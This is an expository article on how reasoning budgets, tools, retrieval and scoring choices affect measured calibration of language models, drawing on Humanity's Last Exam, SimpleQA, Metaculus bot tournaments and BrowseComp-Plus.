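# Compute and tool budgets in tests of language model calibration

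## How calibration is scored and what a model can do before it answers

A language model is calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. If a model attaches 70% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about seventy should be correct. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) match this definition to the "well-calibrated forecaster" that the statistician A. P. Dawid described in 1982.

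Calibration matters because language models often produce fluent answers that are wrong. If a model's confidence is reliable, low confidence indicates that an answer may be wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 200 multiple-choice questions, notes that software can then pass the question to a stronger model, withhold the answer, or ask a person to review it.

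To measure calibration, a tester needs questions with known answers, the model's confidence in each answer it gives, and a formula that compares its confidence with whether its answers were correct. The result also depends on what the tester lets the model do before it answers. Letting a model search the web changes which questions it gets right and how confident it is.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence

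Confidence here means the probability a model gives that an answer is correct. The simplest way to get it is to ask the model, which works even with commercial models whose developers do not expose the internal probabilities. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) prompt each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100% in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. But the model generates the number as text, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that it may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

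A tester with more access can read confidence from token probabilities. Tokens are words and word fragments, and a model computes a probability for every candidate token before it produces the next one. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that an answer would not score lower just for being long. Across five open models and four question sets, they kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that originally produced the answer. A token probability therefore means little unless the report gives the text that came before it.

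The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, drew ten answers per question, had a second model group those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy of the groups, a measure of spread that is zero when all ten agree. A simpler measure is the share of answers that match the most common one. The intuition, as stated in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), is that a confident model should give stable answers across repeated attempts. However, a model can also give the same wrong answer all ten times.

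Testers also mix these methods. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes one estimate that uses the token probabilities of the confidence digits and another that averages the stated confidence over the samples that agree on an answer.

### Four scores on ten answers

In this invented example, models A and B give the same answers to ten questions, six right and four wrong, and differ only in their confidence.

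| Answer | Outcome | Confidence, model A | Confidence, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | right | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | right | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | wrong | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | wrong | 60% | 40% |
| 6 | right | 70% | 90% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 90% |
| 8 | right | 70% | 40% |
| 9 | wrong | 70% | 40% |
| 10 | wrong | 70% | 40% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after the tester has sorted the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence. Each bin counts in proportion to the number of answers in it:

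ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

Model A gives five answers at 60% confidence and gets three right, so the gap is zero. It gives another five at 70% and also gets three right, a gap of 0.10. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. Model B gets all five of its answers at 90% right, a gap of 0.10, and one of its five answers at 40% right, a gap of 0.20. Its ECE is 0.15.

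Root mean square (RMS) calibration error uses the same bins but squares each gap before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. Model A scores √(0.5 × 0.10²), about 0.07, and model B scores √(0.5 × 0.10² + 0.5 × 0.20²), about 0.16. Phan and colleagues use this version for *Humanity's Last Exam*. In early 2025 they reported an error of 89% for GPT-4o, which answered 2.7% of the questions correctly.

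The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and it needs no bins. A right answer at 60% confidence adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 to the total, and a wrong answer at 60% adds 0.36. Averaged over the ten answers, model A scores 0.245 and model B 0.105. For comparison, ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that random guessing on four-choice questions, with 25% confidence every time, gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

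AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. For model A, the right answer has higher confidence in six pairs, lower confidence in six, and equal confidence in twelve, so the AUROC is (6 + 12/2) / 24 = 0.50, no better than guessing. For model B, the right answer has higher confidence in twenty pairs and equal confidence in four, so the AUROC is (20 + 4/2) / 24, or about 0.92.

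| Score | Better when | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | lower | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| RMS calibration error | lower | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | lower | 0.245 | 0.105 |
| AUROC | higher | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Model A has a third of model B's ECE, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Three out of five of its 70% answers are right, the same as for its 60% answers, while all five of model B's 90% answers are right. Lin and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which a model gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives the user no information about any particular answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a more extreme example, a model that is always wrong but has a calibration error of zero because it always states 0% confidence.

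The Brier score measures both properties. Lin and colleagues use a decomposition from Murphy (1973) in which the score equals a calibration term, minus a term for how well confidence separates likely successes from likely failures, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. The score is 0.005 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.245 for model A and 0.025 − 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.105 for model B. Lower scores are better, so model B does better overall because its advantage in separation far outweighs its slightly worse calibration.

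Binning can also hide miscalibration. If the tester puts all ten answers into a single bin, both models have a mean confidence of 65% and an accuracy of 60%, so both get an ECE of 0.05. Model B is underconfident at 90% and overconfident at 40%, but the two errors largely cancel inside one wide bin. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, leaving sampling noise aside, binning can only reduce the apparent error. Narrow bins don't solve this, because each holds too few answers to give a steady estimate.

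Papers differ in how they bin predictions. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, puts 100 predictions in each bin, while *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of mathematical proofs in computer science, sets the bin size to 40. ffrench-Constant and colleagues divide the confidence scale into ten equal parts.

For these reasons, a single calibration score is weak evidence. Kim and Kang recommend reporting a ranking score such as AUROC alongside ECE, and *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC. A change in accuracy alone can also change ECE, which complicates any comparison between tests run under different conditions.

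### The parts of a setting

A setting is everything a test lets the model do before answering, and how the tester gets the model's confidence. Its main parts are the length of reasoning, code execution, document retrieval, the number of attempts, and any extra computation used to get the confidence. A budget is a limit on one of these parts, counted in tokens, tool calls, time, money or attempts.

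Many current models write reasoning tokens before the visible answer, breaking the problem down and trying several approaches. According to OpenAI's documentation, one response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. The company hides the reasoning text but reports the token count and charges for it. Customers choose an effort level, which on some models ranges from "none" to "max", but a level doesn't fix the number of tokens, because the models use fewer on simpler tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests with effort set to "none", so a tester cannot switch its reasoning off that way. Phan and colleagues let the reasoning models use far more tokens than the others on *Humanity's Last Exam*, and published the average counts alongside the scores.

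With code execution, the model writes a program, a separate computer runs it, and the output goes into the text the model is working from. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* runs Python in a sandbox, a virtual machine isolated from other systems. If a program fails, the model can revise it and run it again, so a single answer may involve several runs.

Retrieval gives a model documents from either a fixed collection or the live web. OpenAI's file search, for example, searches a customer's uploaded files by meaning as well as by keyword, and Xuan and colleagues used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for much of their work. On the live web, a model may do one quick lookup, or, in the fuller version that OpenAI describes, a reasoning model refines its searches as it reads the results. Tests that use the live web are harder to repeat because its contents change.

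The number of attempts affects the answer as well as the confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* tests a variant that gives the model four attempts at most questions and 32 at problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and grades the answer that most attempts agree on. *TCSAlgBench* instead scores confidence against the success of each individual proof, and separately counts how many problems at least one of several runs solves.

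Methods of estimating confidence also differ in how much compute they use. In Podolak and Verma's experiments, a direct answer with a stated confidence number took about 15 tokens, while the ten samples used to measure entropy took about 218, roughly fourteen times as many. Unless the tester evens out the budgets, comparing these two methods also means comparing different amounts of compute.

Differences in tools and time are easy to overlook. For the human baseline in *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave a volunteer the same questions and answer format as the models and asked for confidence in the same way, but the volunteer also had internet access and exactly one minute per question. One category covers details such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel, and being able to look them up makes it a different task.

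### One question of fact and one of arithmetic

Podolak and Verma illustrate their methods with the question of where Charles Babbage was born. He was born in London, but Cambridge is an easy mistake because he studied there.

A model that answers immediately has only the associations it learned in training, and may well write "Cambridge" with high confidence. Longer reasoning adds no new documents, but it can bring up other candidates. In the illustration, the model starts with Cambridge, considers the right answer, London, and then returns to Cambridge with 80% confidence. With web search, the model would probably find a biography that gives London. Its confidence would then depend on whether the page is reliable and whether the model has read it correctly, and hardly at all on what it learned about Babbage in training.

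An arithmetic problem in *ConfidenceBench* is to multiply the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and round to the nearest integer. Since √867 is 29.4448…, the digit is 4, and 4 × 21.354 rounds to 85. A model that answers immediately has to produce 85 without writing down any working. If it has room to reason, it can work out each root digit by digit and check the result by squaring, so more reasoning can supply the missing answer, unlike in the Babbage case.

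A code tool can compute the square roots reliably, but the program may not match the question. A program that first rounds √867 to three decimals gets 29.445, picks out a 5, and prints 107. High confidence in that output would be misplaced, because the program correctly carried out the wrong calculation.

So each question has three confidences, and there is no reason to expect a model to be equally well calibrated in all of them. Designers and users of these tests can take one of three views about which to score. The first is that every model should answer without tools and under the same conditions, so that differences in scores reflect the models themselves. The second is that a test should score the whole system people use, including search and code, because people will act on its confidence. The third is that confidence only has meaning relative to an evidence state (the question plus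 the information the model has at that moment), so a test should score it separately for each stated amount of evidence and computation.

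## The case for testing every model without tools

In a closed-book test, a model can use only its training and its own reasoning. The strict version also rules out running code. If the model then attaches 90% confidence to a wrong answer, the error cannot have come from a misleading web page or a faulty program. Supporters of testing without tools want a score that measures whether a model's confidence reflects the limits of its own knowledge.

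Search makes it harder to measure how well a model judges its own answers. Suppose two models are equally good at this, but one laboratory's search tool returns better pages. Its model will get more questions right and may well look better calibrated, although the difference comes from the search tool. A closed-book test is also easier to repeat than one on the live web, because a tester can reuse the same questions and prompt for years. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that tests models itself, makes a related argument in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* that running one set of evaluations on every model allows "apples-to-apples comparisons".

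Closed-book confidence also matters to people who use models with search, because such a model has to decide when to look something up. If it assigns 95% confidence to Cambridge as Babbage's birthplace, it may answer without running the search that could have corrected the error.

### How Humanity's Last Exam measures calibration

The best-known test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which CAIS built with the company Scale AI. Phan, Gatti and colleagues describe the final version in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026). About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require a short exact answer.

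The system prompt requires an explanation, then the answer, then the confidence percentage, so even a model without hidden reasoning writes out some reasoning before it answers. Scale AI, which runs the official leaderboard for the exam by Phan and colleagues, sets the temperature to zero where it can. This minimizes variation in a model's output.

A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, judges each response. It receives the question, the response and the correct answer. It extracts the response's final answer, explains whether it matches the correct one, marks it right or wrong, and copies out the stated confidence. It accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction for a decimal, and a small margin of error on numerical problems. If the response states no confidence, the judge records 100%.

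A script then computes the RMS calibration error from the judge's output. The code comes from *PixMix*, a 2022 paper on image classifiers. By default, the code sorts the answers by confidence and puts about 100 in each bin.

The rule on missing confidence can greatly affect the measured calibration error when a model refuses questions. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in HLE. If the judge marked every refusal as wrong at 100% confidence, and the refusals were in separate bins from the other answers, the RMS error would be √(0.09 × 1²) = 0.30 even if the model were perfectly calibrated on every other question. Some testers instead let Claude Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions, so the score reflects both models.

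### From an error of 89 to an error of 39

The first eight rows below come from Phan and colleagues and are now out of date. The last four show newer models' results on Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam by Phan and colleagues, as of 1 May 2026. The last column marks the models that the organisers used to screen out easy questions.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Used to screen questions |
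|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | yes |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | yes |
| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73 | no |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75 | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | no |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | no |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | no |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | no |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | no |
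| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | no |

The most accurate entry on Phan and colleagues' leaderboard now answers 54.8% of the questions correctly and has a calibration error of 39. The entry with the lowest calibration error, 20, answers 46.5% correctly.

Much of this improvement could come from higher accuracy alone, without models becoming any more cautious. A hypothetical model that stated 93% confidence on every question would have a calibration error of about 90 with GPT-4o's accuracy and about 38 with the current leader's, which are almost exactly the published errors.

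Accuracy can't account for all the differences in calibration error between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro has an error of 72 at 21.6% accuracy, while another entry on the leaderboard has an error of only 34 at 20.3%. A little evidence suggests that such differences carry over from one test to another. On *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate of fifteen models, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score. On the exam by Phan and colleagues in February 2026, this Gemini model was again more accurate than Claude (45.9% against 34.4%) but had a higher calibration error (50 against 46). These results would be expected if calibration were partly a property of the model itself, though they come from only one pair of models, and the gap in error on the exam is only four points.

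The newest models are increasingly tested on a different version of the exam. In September 2026, CAIS and Scale AI launched HLE-Diamond, a subset of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 80.2% accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of the independent evaluation company Artificial Analysis, now lists the original exam as a legacy test. The company runs HLE-Diamond without tools but measures only accuracy, not calibration.

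### How the organisers chose the questions

The organisers accepted an exact-answer question only if every model in their screening got it wrong. For a multiple-choice question, they allowed one model to get it right, in case of a lucky guess. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went to human reviewers.

This selection distorts calibration as well as accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model that answered 100 questions at 70% confidence would get 70 right. If a test kept only the 30 it missed, the model would score zero and look 70 points overconfident. In practice, models' answers vary between attempts, so Phan and colleagues still saw some correct answers from the models they had used for screening.

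Those four models have errors between 83 and 89, and no other model in the table has an error above 75. They are also among the oldest, so selection may be only part of the reason. Still, Claude 4 Sonnet was no more accurate than o1, and its error was eight points lower.

After the first release, the organisers also used GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o search and Perplexity's Sonar models to find questions that a model answered correctly with search and incorrectly without it. They checked each of these questions by hand, removed the ones that were easy to find on the web, and replaced some of them with questions from a reserve.

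So the content of this closed-book exam depends on what search tools could do in early 2025. A better search engine would have led the organisers to remove more questions. Because they removed many of the questions on which search helped most, the gain from search on HLE probably understates the gain on ordinary factual questions. The removal seems to have had little effect on closed-book results, since Phan and colleagues report similar model performance before and after it.

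Errors in the answer key also distort calibration scores, because a model that is right and highly confident loses points wherever the key is wrong. In their final audit, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the published answer on 15.4% of the questions. Experts make mistakes too, so the share of published answers that are wrong may differ from this figure. The organisers now also publish HLE-Rolling, a version they keep correcting. In September 2026 they swapped some of its easier questions for harder ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with those above.

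### Two measures of calibration in SimpleQA

HLE took its method of asking models for their confidence from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Each question has a single answer that the question writers backed with a web page, so a model with a good search tool can look up many of the answers. Testing without tools measures what the model remembers and whether it can tell when it doesn't remember.

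Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. They compared the model's stated confidence percentages with its accuracy. They also asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence.

OpenAI's models consistently overstated their confidence when they had to give it as a percentage, but o1-preview was close to calibrated by the frequency measure. A closed-book test can therefore make the same model look overconfident or well calibrated, depending on how the tester measures confidence. HLE uses only the stated percentage. One reason to prefer that method is that it takes less compute, since the frequency measure requires 100 answers per question, or more than 430,000 for all of SimpleQA.

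Other closed-book tests of factual knowledge let the model decline to answer instead of asking for its confidence. Artificial Analysis runs one called AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions, allows no tools, and gives separate credit for accuracy and for a low hallucination rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 takes a similar approach to closed-book factual questions. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, by less than the margin of error.

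These results are relevant to whether a model can identify questions it is likely to get wrong. But declining is a yes-or-no decision that depends on how much weight the model gives to avoiding mistakes. Two models could be equally well calibrated and still have very different rates of wrong answers if one answers whenever it is at least 40% confident and the other only when it is at least 80% confident.

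### What "no tools" leaves open

A rule against tools doesn't set how long a model may reason. Scale AI lists one entry as "Sonnet 5.5 (xhigh)", where "xhigh" is the effort level, and running the same model at a lower level would be a different test. On this exam, Phan and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of output tokens up to about 16,000 and then fell. Supporters of closed-book testing can reasonably fix the effort level or cap the tokens and publish the choice, but they would be conceding that "no tools" only partly describes a test setting.

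Closed-book results seem stable when the same organisation repeats the same protocol, but different testers agree less well, which weakens the claim that these results are easy to repeat. Between February and May 2026, Scale AI's accuracy figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview moved only from 45.9% to 46.4%, and its error figure from 50 to 51. Claude Opus 4.6, however, scores 34.4% on Scale AI's leaderboard and 40.0% in Anthropic's own no-tools test. That gap of almost six points is larger than many of those between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Anthropic used a different judge, Claude Opus 4.6 itself, and reasoning effort may also have differed.

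A closed-book test also can't rule out that a model saw the answers in training. The questions have been public since early 2025, and Anthropic says the training data of Claude Fable 5.1 runs to June 2026. A model that learned some of the answers would give them correctly and with high confidence, which would improve its calibration score even if it were no better at judging its own limits. The organisers keep a private set of questions to detect this, but Scale AI doesn't publish models' scores on it.

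### What the laboratories report

Developers now often publish results on Humanity's Last Exam, by Phan and colleagues, both with and without tools. When Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave both figures for its own models and for one model each from OpenAI and Google.

| Model | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
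| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.1% | 12.3 |

Tools raise every score and change how the models rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 without tools, but lower than both with tools.

In the run with tools, Mythos Preview could search, open web pages and execute code. It could also use up to 3 million tokens in total, with the system condensing the text every 50,000 tokens, so some of its gain may come from the larger token budget. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had Claude Opus 4.6 read every transcript for signs that the model had found the answers there. Confirmed cases counted as wrong. A closed-book test is more practical because it doesn't need these safeguards.

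By September 2026, Anthropic's system card listed HLE under "agentic search" and gave the blocked sources in an appendix. HLE's organisers had tried to write questions that a search could not answer, but Anthropic now uses them to show how well its model searches.

The technology company Zoom collects developers' results in its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. Zoom started the list partly because the official leaderboard focuses on models without tools. It marks entries whose developers mention filtering out sources that contain the exam, and warns that these filters may be imperfect.

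Neither of these comparisons includes calibration error. Anthropic's paired results for models from all three laboratories give only accuracy, as does Zoom's list. Scale AI publishes calibration errors, but not in pairs with and without tools. Tools added 13 points to Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy, but these results don't show how much its confidence changed. If its confidence rose by more than 13 points, the model became more overconfident with tools, and if it rose by less, the model became less overconfident.

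Critics of closed-book testing also point out that few people use a model without tools, since the popular assistants can search the web. Supporters can reply that a baseline need not resemble ordinary use. Doctors measure blood pressure at rest, although patients spend much of the day moving about, because readings taken under the same condition are comparable between patients and over time. Closed-book scores can be compared between models and over time in the same way, provided that the tester also fixes the reasoning effort, the prompt and the judge.

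The reply works for tracking models over time and for finding the source of an error, but less well for choosing a model. A law firm that wanted an assistant with search and went by closed-book accuracy would choose Gemini 3.1 Pro over Claude Opus 4.6, though Gemini is slightly less accurate with search. The two models' closed-book calibration errors of 50 and 46 may be just as poor a guide to which model's confidence the firm could trust with search on.

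## The case for testing the system people use, with its tools

A lawyer who asks an assistant with search about a precedent uses the confidence it reports to decide whether to check the answer. That confidence depends on the model and on the pages the search engine chose. It may also depend on the software around the model, which can limit how many pages the model opens or combine several drafts into one answer. Supporters of testing whole systems argue that testers should score the confidence produced by this same setup, because a closed-book test can measure a system that people don't use.

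A model that is well calibrated without tools may be poorly calibrated with them. It could be good at judging its own memory but poor at judging web pages or whether it has searched enough.

In some systems, the confidence that the user sees combines several responses from the model. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs simple bots that search the web, give a model the same prompt five times, and submit a combination of the five probabilities. A test of one response would miss the effect of combining them. Similarly, people judge a weather service by whether it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and they would learn little from scoring one of its computer models without satellite data.

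Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, ask when someone should trust an AI agent's forecast over the price in a prediction market, where people bet on events. They found that search improved forecasts on average but sometimes made them worse, and concluded that an agent needs an explicit policy for when to search, when to rely on the model's training, and when to stop. A closed-book test can't evaluate that policy because the agent has no search tool to use.

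OpenAI has measured factual errors on ChatGPT's production traffic with browsing switched on. About 4.5% of the claims made by gpt-5-thinking, a model from 2025, were wrong, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. These figures don't include the models' confidence, so they don't show whether users had any warning of the errors.

### How Metaculus tests forecasting bots

Forecasting tournaments are the clearest working example of this approach. When a bot gives "yes" an 80% chance, that forecast is also its confidence that "yes" will turn out to be right. Metaculus holds three tournaments for bots a year, each with a $50,000 prize pool and 300 to 500 questions. One question in spring 2026 was whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March.

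The rules of the first tournament, in 2024, let a bot use any model or tool and any resource generally available to human forecasters. Metaculus allowed bots to read public forecasts on other sites. The main restriction was "no human in the loop". Owners could not enter forecasts by hand, let their own opinion on a question influence the bot, or preview its forecast on an open question and then adjust it. The spring 2026 rules in Metaculus's *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* keep this ban. They also say that bots must post their reasoning with each forecast and that bot makers must let Metaculus inspect their code.

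The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, shows how much research these rules permit. Its maker says it gathers news, runs several deep-research services in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question, and combines the forecasts from several runs.

In spring 2026, Metaculus opened a new question to the bots every two hours and closed it after an hour and a half, which in effect gave each bot a strict time budget. Metaculus scored only the forecast standing at the close. Ten professional forecasters (Pros) had three days per question, and the bots' window was the last hour and a half of that time, so both groups had the same public information at the moment of scoring. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them.

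Metaculus left the method open because it wanted to compare the best bots with the best humans, and because requiring makers to disclose their prompts and designs could have kept proprietary systems away. The questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so bots can't look up the answers and the organisers don't need to police what bots read.

To compare bots with people, Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one team forecast, does the same for the Pros, and computes a head-to-head score on each question:

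Score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

The score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability), where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave 70% to an event, the Pros gave 80%, and it happened, the bots score 100 × ln(0.70/0.80), or about −13. If the bots gave it 99% and it didn't happen, they score 100 × ln(0.01/0.20), or about −300, so the score heavily penalizes overconfidence. Like the Brier score, it rewards both calibration and the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones, so it doesn't measure calibration separately.

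Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score for each season. Zero would be a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it about 0.26% less. The summer gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Wilson also found that a team of all 274 bots would have scored −12.08, so the choice of which forecasts to combine changed the score by far more than the remaining gap between the best bots and the Pros.

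The software around the model, often called scaffolding, seems to matter more than it did. The best of Metaculus' own simple bots finished 2nd out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th out of 134 in autumn 2025, and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. After surveying 39 developers about the autumn tournament, Metaculus concluded that "scaffolding choices make a much larger difference" once everyone uses frontier models. If so, a test that gives every model the same simple prompt will increasingly understate what a well-built system can do.

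However, newer models explain some of this decline. Entrants could update their bots during the spring season, while Metaculus did not change its own. Nine of the ten best-placed entrants who answered its survey used GPT-5.4, but the best simple bot ran on GPT-5.1. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

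### Objections to scoring the whole system

Opponents first object that tests on the live web are hard to repeat. Tournaments are even harder to repeat, because once a question has resolved, a new bot can find the answer online.

On tests with fixed questions, answers leak in a similar way when someone posts the questions with solutions and the system finds the post.

Although forecasting bots can't find the answer, they can look up other people's probabilities. Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, criticizes this in *Not So Fast*, arguing that an AI anchored to market prices "will move when the market moves". The firm has a commercial interest in the question, but some evidence supports its argument. ForecastBench, a separate forecasting test, gives entrants the current market price on some questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that by August 2026, 442 entrants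 had scored worse than they would have by repeating that price, and none had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of entrants.

Supporters can answer that a probability copied from a market is still useful if it is well calibrated, but this holds only where a market exists. There is no market price for whether a company's own supplier will deliver on time, so a score earned by copying prices is little evidence of how the system would do on such questions.

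Products can also change without a new name. A company might lower its assistant's default reasoning effort to save money, and a tester who recorded only the product's name couldn't explain the new score. The effect could be large. Metaculus ran two bots that differed only in the reasoning effort of GPT-5.1, and the high-effort one averaged 11.3 points against the other simple bots, compared with 4.6 for the standard one. Supporters can fairly say that the score should change when the product does, since users get the changed product too. But a single test then describes the product only on the day of the test, so the tester has to keep repeating it.

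Perhaps the most serious objection is that the developer can't tell from a poor score whether to fix the model or the search engine.

Metaculus deals with this by running controlled comparisons alongside the open contest. In spring 2026, it gave 65 of its own bots the same prompt and varied the model or the search service. Eleven used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements, and no search provider was clearly better than the rest. In the Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, which opens in December 2026, entrants will forecast the results of social science experiments. One of its two divisions allows any approach, to find the best possible performance, and the other is for reproducible methods.

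### Blocked pages and frozen collections

A tester can reduce leaks by blocking pages known to contain the answers, as Anthropic did when it ran Humanity's Last Exam with tools. The system can still use the rest of the web, so the test stays close to ordinary use. But a blocklist covers only the copies that someone has found, and other pages still change between runs. For past events, Lee and colleagues limited *TimeSeek*'s agents to search results from before the forecast date and withheld market prices. Such date filters can let later information through when someone has edited an old page.

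A stronger remedy is to replace the web with a fixed collection of documents. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built such a collection for BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 hard questions for agents browsing the live web. They grant that live tests can compare complete systems "at a given time", but argue that researchers can learn little from them about the underlying models.

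To build the collection, Chen and colleagues gave o3 each question with its answer and had it search for pages supporting every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking these pages and looking for missing ones, after which 830 questions remained. To make the search difficult, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, then added pages that Google returned for the simpler questions. The collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of six pages of evidence and 76 distracting pages per question.

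The model writes search queries, and for each one a retriever (the program that picks documents) returns the start of five documents. The model then gives an answer and a confidence percentage, and the tester computes calibration error as in Humanity's Last Exam. Because the set of documents is fixed, the tester can change the retriever and keep the model, or change the model and keep the retriever. The table compares BM25, an older retriever that matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that matches meaning. The models are now old, but they illustrate the method well.

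| Model | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, Qwen3 | Calibration error, BM25 | Calibration error, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 13.5 | 9.1 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 12.6 | 16.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 22.0 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 69.0 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% | 29.3 | 21.6 |

The better retriever raised the accuracy of all ten models for which Chen and colleagues report calibration, and lowered the calibration error of eight. The differences between models were larger than these changes. With the Qwen3 retriever, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally accurate, ran nine or ten searches per question, and found similar shares of the evidence (37% and 40%). Yet GPT-4.1's calibration error was 33 points higher. The search tool can't explain that gap, because both models used the same one. If two commercial assistants, each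 with its own search engine, differed this much, we couldn't rule out the search engine as the cause.

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence pages directly, and it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Its score of 14.6% with BM25 was therefore mostly due to not finding the documents it needed. The retriever was only part of the reason, since o3 reached 49.3% with BM25 by searching more than twice as often.

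### What a frozen collection loses

This control makes the test less realistic. People expect a search assistant to open whole pages, but in the main test models saw only the first 512 tokens of each document. For 13.5% of the questions, this truncation removed the answer from every document that contained it. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open full documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, while its calibration error barely changed.

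A collection of 100,000 pages is also tiny next to the web. Chen and colleagues enlarged it to almost 9.8 million documents and retested two weak models. The Qwen3 retriever still beat BM25, but with one of the models, Qwen3-32B, its lead shrank from 6.9 points of accuracy to 1.7. They didn't report calibration error for these runs, so we don't know how the size of the collection affects it. Larger frozen collections now exist. *CORE* (2026) uses a version of the test that runs BrowseComp-Plus questions on 553 million web documents, which other researchers had gathered independently of the benchmark.

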